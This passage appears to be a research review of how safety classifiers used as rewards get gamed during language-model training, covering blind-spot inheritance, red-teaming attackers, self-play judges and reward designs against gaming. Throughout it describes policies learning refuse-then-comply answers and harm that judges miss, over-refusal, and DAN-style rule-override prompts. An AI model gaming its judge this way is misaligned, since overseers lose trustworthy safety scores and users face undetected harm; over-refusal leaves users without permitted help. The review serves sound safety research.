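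The difference between the two tasks may explain why Jev's probability worked better. A small model often can't solve a hard mathematics problem, so a convincing wrong answer may be the best it can do, but it can almost always refuse a harmful request. If that is the reason, Jev's results may not apply to training that penalises refusals of harmful prompts, as the Qwen team's hybrid reward did.

Fixing a known weakness in a judge may also help less than developers hope. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their mathematics runs with a rule that rejected one of the worthless patterns the judge accepted. In each run, the policy learned to exploit another one instead. They had taught the policy all 14 patterns beforehand, so it had more alternatives than most models would. But a safety judge may also have several weaknesses that a policy can already exploit.

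## Does the trained model inherit the classifier's blind spots?

A reward classifier's blind spots, meaning the kinds of harm it regularly misses, can persist in the policy after training ends. The policy may have earned reward for such harm and learned to produce more of it, or it may have produced the harm before training and continued because the classifier never penalised it. Someone may also have tampered with the reward model so that policies trained on it pick up a hidden fault, a case covered by research on poisoned reward models.

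The invented example with four types of output covers both accidental cases. Missed harm grew from 4% to 20% of outputs when the classifier gave it a reward of 0.95, and fell to 3.3% when the reward was 0.75. If the classifier had given this harm 0.05, like the harm it catches, training would have cut it to about 0.003%. Nearly all of the remaining 3.3% is therefore due to the blind spot, although training didn't add any of it.

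"Inherit" is a loose word here, because the classifier fails to recognise a kind of harm, while the policy has a habit of writing it and might recognise it if asked. To show that the classifier caused this habit, researchers would have to train a second policy from the same starting model with a different classifier. *Jev-as-a-Reward* comes close to making this comparison. According to gpt-oss's labels, confident misses rose in the WildGuard runs, mostly through answers that refused and then complied, but fell in nearly all the runs that used Jev's probability. This suggests that WildGuard caused the increase.

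### Reusing the reward classifier as a filter

Developers can also run a classifier on a deployed model's outputs and block whatever it flags. Reusing the reward classifier for this is convenient, but training has already removed most of what it would block. The table shows the effect of a filter with a threshold of 0.5 on the example in which missed harm receives a reward of 0.75.

| | Before training | After training |
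|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs the filter blocks | 60% | 0.05% |
| Harmful outputs the filter passes | 4% | 3.3% |
| Share of harm blocked | 94% | 1.3% |

The classifier scores every type of output exactly as it did before training, but it is now almost useless as a filter because training already removes the harm it would catch.

In this case, a stricter threshold that blocks everything with a reward below 0.78 would stop the missed harm and still pass the harmless on-topic answers, which receive 0.80. But if missed harm received 0.95, any threshold high enough to block it would also block all the on-topic answers, leaving only refusals.

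These numbers are only illustrative, and real effects seem to vary a lot. In the Qwen3Guard experiment, WildGuard flagged about two-thirds as many non-thinking responses as the larger judge before hybrid training, but only one-seventh as many afterwards. If the larger judge was right, a WildGuard filter could have caught at most those shares of the unsafe responses. The drop occurred even though WildGuard hadn't supplied the reward. The change was much smaller in one of the main runs of *Jev-as-a-Reward*, where the share of harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 14% to 18%.

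Reusing the classifier as a filter still has some value. A new kind of attack may get the policy to produce openly harmful text that it had learned to avoid on its training prompts, and the classifier would probably catch this. But the filter adds little protection against harmful behavior that remains after training.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* recommends a different kind of reuse, filtering a model's responses with the classifier used to train the attacker. An attack counts as successful only if this classifier flags the response, so the filter would look nearly perfect in a test against that attacker. The test would leave out harmful responses that the classifier misses.

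### Gaps left by a gamed attacker

A classifier's blind spots can also affect a model that never received its scores as a reward. When an attacker model is rewarded using those scores and a target model is tuned on the attacker's successful prompts, the target learns only from what the attacker found. An attacker that exploits the classifier's false alarms supplies prompts that the target already answers safely, and one that has collapsed supplies the same prompt many times. The attacker earns no reward for harm that the classifier misses, so few of the prompts that draw out such harm will reach the target's training data.

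*Learning diverse attacks* measured the effect of collapse. The researchers took 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers, had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each set. They tested every copy against every attacker and scored the replies with Llama Guard. The table shows the percentage of toxic replies to two attackers. One is GPT-2, given five example prompts to imitate and no classifier reward. The other is the GFlowNet attacker with its second stage. The original Gemma gave toxic replies to 85.2% of that attacker's prompts.

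| Source of the tuning prompts | GPT-2 with examples | Full GFlowNet attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on toxic prompts | 18.5 | 92.3 |
| GPT-2 with examples | 15.2 | 82.5 |
| REINFORCE attacker (collapsed) | 17.2 | 81.1 |
| GFlowNet attacker, first stage only | 17.7 | 88.1 |
| Full GFlowNet attacker | 1.7 | 3.75 |

(The table leaves out the attacker trained with novelty rewards. Two of the figures for the model tuned on its prompts match the original Gemma's to two decimal places, so they may not be separate measurements.)

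Tuning the model on the collapsed attacker's prompts barely helped against the full GFlowNet attacker. It did cut toxic replies to the collapsed attacker's own prompts from 98% to zero, so the defence would have looked perfect to a developer who tested only on those prompts. Copies tuned on other attackers' prompts also gave no toxic replies to them, because the repeated attack was so fragile that almost any refusal training stopped it.

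Variety alone wasn't enough either. The first-stage GFlowNet attacker generated varied prompts, but few of them succeeded against Gemma, and tuning on them gave no protection against the full attacker. Only the full attacker's prompts were both varied and mostly successful.

The 3.75% makes the method look better than it is, though, because the same attacker supplied both the tuning prompts and the test prompts. The paper describes only one set of 1,024 prompts per attacker, so the tuning and test prompts may be the same. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to the tuned model. The 1.7% in the other column is a fairer result because the test prompts came from a different attacker than the tuning prompts.

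But Llama Guard scored all the replies, and it had also been used to reward the GFlowNet attacker. The attacker's training therefore discouraged any harm that Llama Guard misses, and the test couldn't detect that harm. The tuned model's scores on six general benchmarks fell by 1.1 points at most, but those benchmarks contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they can't rule out over-refusal.

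### Self-play with a shared judge

Recent methods train the attacker and the defender together, so each has to adapt to the other. The same judge often scores both, so one of its mistakes can change both rewards.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, have one language model play both roles. A judge gives each response a score s from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with a harmful request. The rewards are

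attack reward = (s − 1)/4 and defence reward = (5 − s)/4,

which always add up to 1. If the judge mistakenly gives a harmful answer a 1, the defender earns the full reward for it and the attacker earns nothing for the prompt that drew it. The defender becomes more likely to answer that way, and the attacker becomes less likely to test it. With a false alarm, the attacker earns reward for a prompt that did no harm, and the defender has a reason to refuse next time.

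The method also keeps a pool of failed prompts for the defender to practise on. A prompt enters the pool when its defence reward is below a threshold, and leaves once the reward reaches it. If the judge misses the harm in the defender's answer, the prompt never enters. The defender could also clear a prompt from the pool by replacing a harmful answer that the judge catches with one it misses, as if it had fixed the failure. Wang and colleagues present the coupled rewards as a way to stabilise training and prevent degenerate solutions, but coupling can't correct the judge's score.

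*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical guarantee for a similar method, Self-RedTeam. The theorem says that the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing its strategy alone. It assumes that an unsafe response earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send only that prompt and hold the defender to an average of −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which earns at least 0, so this couldn't be an equilibrium.

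Liu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only safety as the reward model judges it. Harmful responses that the reward model misses also earn at least 0, so a defender that answered every prompt with such a response would satisfy the theorem. Liu and colleagues add that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

In the main experiments, WildGuard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender earns rewards for giving harmless responses, refusing harmful prompts, and answering harmless ones. The attacker receives the opposite rewards, plus a bonus or penalty depending on whether WildGuard's label for its rewritten prompt matches the original request's label.

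Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that WildGuard labels the prompt harmless. If each term is worth 1 point and we ignore the term for correct formatting, the rewards are as follows.

| Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and WildGuard misses it | +2 | −3 |
| Harmful, and WildGuard catches it | 0 | −1 |
| Refusal | 0 | −1 |

When the classifier misses a harmful response, the defender gets a higher reward than it would for refusing, and the same reward as for a safe and helpful answer. This is also the worst outcome for the attacker, so the attacker learns to avoid the prompts that would expose the problem.

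### Are the gains from self-play real?

Liu and colleagues recognise that their safety gains could come from gaming WildGuard, and give three reasons to think otherwise. One is that Qwen2.5-7B did better on eight of 11 safety measures when they trained it with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead of WildGuard. They argue that changing the judge should have made the scores worse if the original gains had come only from fooling WildGuard. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come only from errors peculiar to WildGuard, but guard models miss much of the same harm, and changing the judge wouldn't reveal a blind spot that both models share.

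They also tested three Qwen models with attacks that adapt to the target. Separate judges scored these tests, and attack success fell by about 31% on average. It tended to fall least for the attack that GPT-4o judged, but that attack was also the only one to use several turns of conversation, so the judge may not be the reason.

They also argue that several benchmarks come with their own labels and don't depend on a guard model. Such a label can show that a prompt should be refused, but a person or a program still has to decide whether the model refused it. A response that opens with an apology and then complies could be miscounted as a refusal. The claim that Self-RedTeam improved results on all these benchmarks is also slightly wrong, because Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

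*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent check from a rival team. It retested the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5-7B, using GPT-4o to judge whether responses were harmful. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after self-play training.

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
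|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 16.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 41.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 22.0 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 36.3 |

On three of the four tests, the relative improvement was about the same with GPT-4o as the judge, so most of the improvement there is probably real. On DAN, a set of prompts that tell the model to ignore its rules, the improvement disappeared. Harm that the classifier missed could explain this, but so could a different version of the trained model or different instructions to the judge.

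Paulus and colleagues propose AdvGame, a method that trains separate attacker and defender models. One language model judges both by comparing pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. When they switched to individual scores, the training curves looked better but the defender was less safe by GPT-4o's judgment, with attack success on HarmBench at 14.1% instead of 4.7%. They take this as support for the idea that individual scores are easier to game. They point out that the curves aren't comparable because a different judge produced each one. Less accurate scores could also have weakened the defender without any gaming.

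In *TriPlay-RL*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that a fixed judge can't stay reliable over long training because judgments of harm depend so much on context. They therefore also train the judge, using responses from the ongoing contest that several expert models label by majority vote. This trains the judge on the kind of text the defender currently writes. Voting helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Three experts that each miss 20% of the harm independently would miss about 10% by majority vote, but they would still miss 20% if they all missed the same cases.

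Tan and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy rose steadily, but their 3,000-example test included only cases on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the hard ones. Their evidence that the attacker improved is stronger, because they scored its attacks with GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training they describe. By that measure, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8% to 67.8%.

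*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* relies on one judge even more heavily, using Qwen3Guard to reward both the attacker and the defender and to score the final tests. The defender is a small model that writes a safety instruction to place before the user's prompt. The researchers warn that training it on harmful requests alone can produce the same generic refusal instruction for every input, so they added mathematics questions that the protected model had to answer correctly. These questions discourage blanket refusals but do not address harm that Qwen3Guard misses, which would count as a successful defence in the reported rate of 99.61%.

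### How long do inherited flaws last?

It is unclear how long an inherited flaw survives further training. The formula for the optimum suggests that a corrected classifier could remove one quickly. Suppose a second run starts from the policy with 20% missed harm, and the new classifier gives those harmful outputs a score of 0.05. With a beta of 0.1, they would make up about 0.003% of outputs at the new optimum. If the new classifier has the same blind spot and still scores them at 0.95, their share would be about 21%.

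Even a corrected classifier can penalise only what the policy writes during the new run. If the flaw appears mainly on medical questions and the new prompts contain none, any improvement on those questions has to come from generalisation. In the first run, the KL penalty held the policy close to a model that rarely produced the harm. If developers use the trained policy as the new reference, the penalty may work against the correction by helping to preserve the harmful behaviour.

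The tuning experiment with Gemma hints that refusal training removes some weaknesses more easily than others. The collapsed attacker's single prompt stopped working after refusal training on unrelated prompts, but the full GFlowNet attacker's varied prompts still succeeded 81% to 92% of the time unless the training had targeted them. These weaknesses were Gemma's own rather than inherited from a reward classifier. The training was also brief, so longer or broader training might have removed more of them.

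## Which reward designs reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

Most reward designs against gaming try to prevent over-refusal by rewarding the policy for being helpful as well as safe. This works fairly well, but it also raises the reward for harmful answers that help the user and that the classifier misses. To reduce missed harm, developers have to make the classifier harder to fool or limit how far the policy can move from the original model.

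### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual single preference ranking with two, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Crowdworkers marked whether each response was safe in all of 14 harm categories, then ranked the responses both ways. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when a single ranking covered both.

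A reward model learned to predict helpfulness, R, and a cost model learned to predict harm, C, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximises average R under the condition that

average C + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how far below zero the average cost must be. The Lagrangian method turns this condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier. The policy is trained to increase

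average R − λ (average C + d),

while λ follows the cost. In the simplest version, each update replaces λ with

max(0, λ + α (average C + d)),

where α is a small step size. The multiplier therefore rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that take images, estimates the average cost with a moving average.

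The next table shows how λ changes which response earns most. The scores are invented, and the last three columns give R − λC.

| Response to a harmful request | R | C | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer, caught | 3 | 4 | 2.2 | −1 | −17 |
| Harmful answer, missed | 3 | −1 | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
| Safe advice | 1 | −1 | 1.2 | 2 | 6 |
| Bare refusal | −2 | −3 | −1.4 | 1 | 13 |

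At a λ of 0.2, harmful responses that the classifier catches get a higher reward than safe advice. The policy writes more of them, the average cost goes over the limit and λ rises. At a λ of 5, a bare refusal gets the highest reward, but a policy that refuses everything has a very low average cost, so λ falls again and safe advice regains its advantage. The method restrains over-refusal in this way, but it does not restrain harmful responses that the classifier misses. These get a higher reward than safe advice at every λ because they are more helpful at the same measured cost. They also keep the average cost low, so they do not push λ up.

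Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the moving multiplier in GPT-4's comparisons. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful, which suggests that it didn't achieve this by refusing everything. However, the researchers didn't count refusals of harmless requests.

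A limit on the average also allows safe responses to offset harmful ones. With the costs in the table and d at 0, a policy could meet the limit even if 43% of its responses were harmful answers that the cost model catches and the rest were refusals. Raising d to 2 would reduce that share to 14%. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that require the limit to hold with high confidence, or that constrain the whole distribution of costs. These methods still depend on the cost model's scores, so they can't detect harm that it misses.

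### Rules for a good refusal

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily human preference data can cause over-refusal. The first model the OpenAI team trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless prompt in their test. Only a third of the harmless training prompts had an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

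Their alternative was to have a language model check each response against simple statements, such as whether it contains a short apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content. The reward is

total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where φᵢ is usually the probability that statement i is true and wᵢ is its weight. A written policy determines whether a prompt calls for a plain refusal, a gentler one (for someone considering self-harm, for instance) or a full answer, and the weights depend on which applies. The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic responses that the rules had ranked, which took a few minutes on a laptop. They labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

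Under these rules, refusing a harmless request lowers the reward. Disallowed content anywhere in a response, even after an apology, puts the response in the worst class. That should discourage the refuse-then-comply answers found in the WildGuard runs, if the grader detects the harmful part.

The table gives results for the largest models, in per cent. The human evaluators were members of the research team, who didn't know which model wrote each response. The last column uses real user prompts that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. The human-data model is a second version, trained after the researchers added more examples of bad refusals.

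| Training | Safe (human) | No over-refusal (human) | Safe (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 |

Using the rules instead of human safety data reduced over-refusal from 15.3% to 3.0% but increased unsafe responses from 0% to 2.7%. As measured by Llama Guard 2, the increase was from 1.2% to 4.8%. A developer worried about rare but severe harm might reasonably prefer the model trained on human data.

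The method also needs a detailed policy and a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Smaller graders led to more over-refusal, but safety stayed about the same. Rules are harder to write for subjective qualities, so Mu and colleagues left those to the ordinary reward model.

### Paying for the most helpful safe answer

Under Mu and colleagues' policy, the prompt determined whether the model should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this is brittle because a prompt often doesn't reveal what the user wants. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused to give the same information when the request was worded more suspiciously.

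Their method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and a minor violation of the safety policy gets an intermediate safety score. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. Four responses to a harmful request might earn the following invented scores.

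| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Harmful answer, caught | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful answer, missed | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Because the reward multiplies the scores, neither an empty refusal nor an obviously harmful answer can earn much, but a harmful answer that the classifier misses earns the most. With a beta of 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the odds of such an answer, relative to a refusal that offers alternatives, by about 13. Using the safety score alone as the reward would reduce those odds by about 40%. The Qwen team's hybrid reward creates a similar incentive to produce harmful answers that the classifier misses.

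Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training, using two otherwise identical versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared the models' responses to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

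These ratings are good evidence that the gain didn't come only from fooling the reward model. They are weaker evidence about harm that takes expertise to recognise, such as a technical detail in a biology answer, because reviewers could miss it too.

An automated grader also scored responses to about 9,000 prompts on several kinds of harm. Safety improved on prompts with unclear intent and stayed about the same on clearly malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures there were probably less severe.

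The paper gives no over-refusal rate. It scores helpfulness from 1 to 4, where a bare refusal gets a 1, and averages the scores of only the responses that the grader considered safe. This average rose by more than a point on malicious prompts, so bare refusals must have become much less common there. The gains on benign prompts were small, and they don't show how often either model wrongly refused.

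GPT-5 also did better than o3. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but the models differ in many other ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research that likewise favours explanations and safer alternatives over bare refusals.

### Ensembles and agreement between judges

Scoring each response with several judges and using the lowest safety score can reduce missed harm, because a low score from any one judge is enough to lower the reward. This helps less when the judges miss the same harm.

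Suppose 80% of the reference policy's outputs on difficult prompts are harmful and the rest are refusals. Each judge misses 10% of the harm. The reward is 0.95 for missed harm, 0.05 for caught harm and 0.99 for refusals, and beta is 0.1. In one version of the example, the judges' errors are independent. In the other, all of them miss the same 5% of the harm, and their other errors are independent. The table shows how much harm all the judges miss before training, and how much of the optimal policy's output is missed harm.

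| Judges | Harm missed, independent | Policy's output, independent | Harm missed, shared errors | Policy's output, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.003% | 5.0% | 12% |

Five judges almost eliminate missed harm if their errors are independent. When they share errors, the second judge helps but the next three add practically nothing, because the policy can still get a high reward from the 5% of harmful outputs that all five miss.

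Actual guard models are closer to the case where the judges share errors. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful responses that Jev confidently missed, so adding it as a second judge would have cut those misses by half rather than by nine-tenths.

A veto also combines the judges' false alarms. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on 5,711 harmless prompts and 3,063 harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 correctly passed 57.1% of the harmless prompts, and WildGuard 91.7%. If a prompt had to pass both, they would wrongly reject between 43% and 51% of harmless prompts, depending on how much their errors overlapped. But the share of harmful prompts that passed would fall from 10.9% with WildGuard alone to about 0.4% if the errors were independent, or to 3.9% at worst. Error rates on responses would differ, but the same trade-off applies.

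In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a safety reward that combines the HarmBench classifier with gpt-oss-120b. It isn't clear how much using both judges helped, because they name only gpt-oss-120b as the reward model in their implementation details. They also used the combined measure to score most of their safety tests. When they trained with a weaker guard model as the reward, the share of one type of attack that the policy resisted fell only from 92.3% to 89.4%.

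Another approach is to average the scores of several reward models and subtract a penalty when they disagree. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 for responses designed to fool one of the models. The penalty therefore mostly adds noise until the policy starts writing unusual text.

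### Training the classifier against an attacker

Bukharin and colleagues used this finding to search for a reward model's mistakes before a policy could exploit them. They trained an attacker with reinforcement learning to write responses that the reward model under attack (R₁) scores highly and a second reward model (R₂) scores poorly. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − k R₂

provided that R₁ exceeds the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it receives a large penalty. They set k to between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model matters far more than an even higher score from the first.

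The attacker succeeded against three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed that the attacker's response was worse than an ordinary one in 79% to 100% of the sampled cases, although the reward model had scored it higher. One model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to responses without punctuation.

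To fix such errors, the researchers paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary responses to the same prompts and marked the ordinary ones as better. They added these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks. Adding many more examples made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar.

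Policies trained against the improved reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a lower risk of training for too long. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

These experiments used general reward models. On a standard test of reward models, accuracy on safety questions barely changed (85.1% with the attacks, 85.4% without). An equivalent attacker for a guard model would write harmful responses that the guard passes but another judge flags. It would get no reward for harm that both miss, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

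### Relabelling the policy's own outputs

A classifier trained on a fixed dataset may become less accurate as the policy's outputs change. Developers can reduce this problem by sampling outputs during training, having people label them, and retraining the classifier on the labeled outputs.

Dai and colleagues did this between their three rounds. In each round they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the current policy, collected new human labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in red-teaming. The cost model separated safe from unsafe responses with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The later responses were probably harder to judge because either the policy or the prompts had changed. The researchers didn't test a version without relabelling, so it isn't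 clear how much of the fall in harmful responses came from relabelling.

Relabelling finds common mistakes much more easily than rare ones, because a random sample may not contain a rare one. It therefore works best after the policy has begun to exploit a mistake and made it common, and developers would then have to continue training to remove what the policy has learned. Sampling more heavily from subjects where the classifier is known to be weak, such as health, would find some mistakes sooner.

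Human labelling is expensive, and Dai and colleagues call the financial cost of their project substantial. Tan and colleagues retrain the judge on labels from several expert models, which is cheaper. But when most of those models miss a harm, the example gets the wrong label, and training on it makes the judge's weakness worse.

### Stronger penalties and early stopping

Developers can also leave the classifier as it is and limit how far training moves the policy. This restrains genuine improvement as well as every form of gaming.

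In the earlier invented example with four types of output, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced refusals and the harm that the classifier misses. But it left more of the harm that the classifier catches, so total harm was about the same.

The stronger penalty looks better if the developer also runs the classifier as a filter on the finished model. The filter would block the harmful outputs the classifier catches, and those it misses would make up about 13% of the outputs that pass, compared with 20% under the weaker penalty. However, the developer would have to run the classifier on every response, and users would receive nothing when it blocks one.

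Gao and colleagues observed that early stopping has a similar effect to a stronger penalty. It also saves computing time, but it is hard to know when to stop. In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against ordinary reward models performed best after about 50 steps in one set-up and 80 in the other. Developers need a measure independent of the reward to find this point, and they may have to check it often, since safety got much worse within 100 steps in one of the Jev runs.

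### Matching designs to failures

Developers can combine any of these designs with a graded reward instead of a yes-or-no one, or with a classifier that has less identity bias. The studies of these designs didn't measure how often the trained models mentioned particular groups, so the entries on avoided subjects are inferences from how each design works.

| Design | Over-refusal and empty answers | Missed harm | Avoided groups and subjects | Main cost |
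|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward and cost models | Reduces them by rewarding helpfulness | No protection, and may encourage it | Helps when the user raises the subject | Separate human labels for helpfulness and harm |
| Rule-based rewards | Reduce over-refusal, from 15.3% to 3.0% in one test | Help only if the grader recognises the harm | Help if the rules call for answers on sensitive subjects | A detailed policy, a large grader and slightly more unsafe responses |
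| Safe completions | Reduce bare refusals | No protection in the reward, and may encourage it | Help when the user raises the subject | A written policy and two grading models |
| Several judges with a veto | Can make over-refusal worse | Reduces it, except where judges share errors | Can make avoidance worse | More false alarms and more computing |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | Little direct effect | Reduces errors that a second model detects | No effect unless the attacker also looks for false alarms | About three times the computing |
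| Relabelling the policy's outputs | Helps if people also label refusals of harmless requests | Reduces it once it is common enough to sample | Helps if people also label harmless mentions of groups | Repeated human labelling |
| Stronger KL penalty or early stopping | Limits the increase | Usually limits the increase | Limits the loss | Leaves more of the harm that the classifier can detect |
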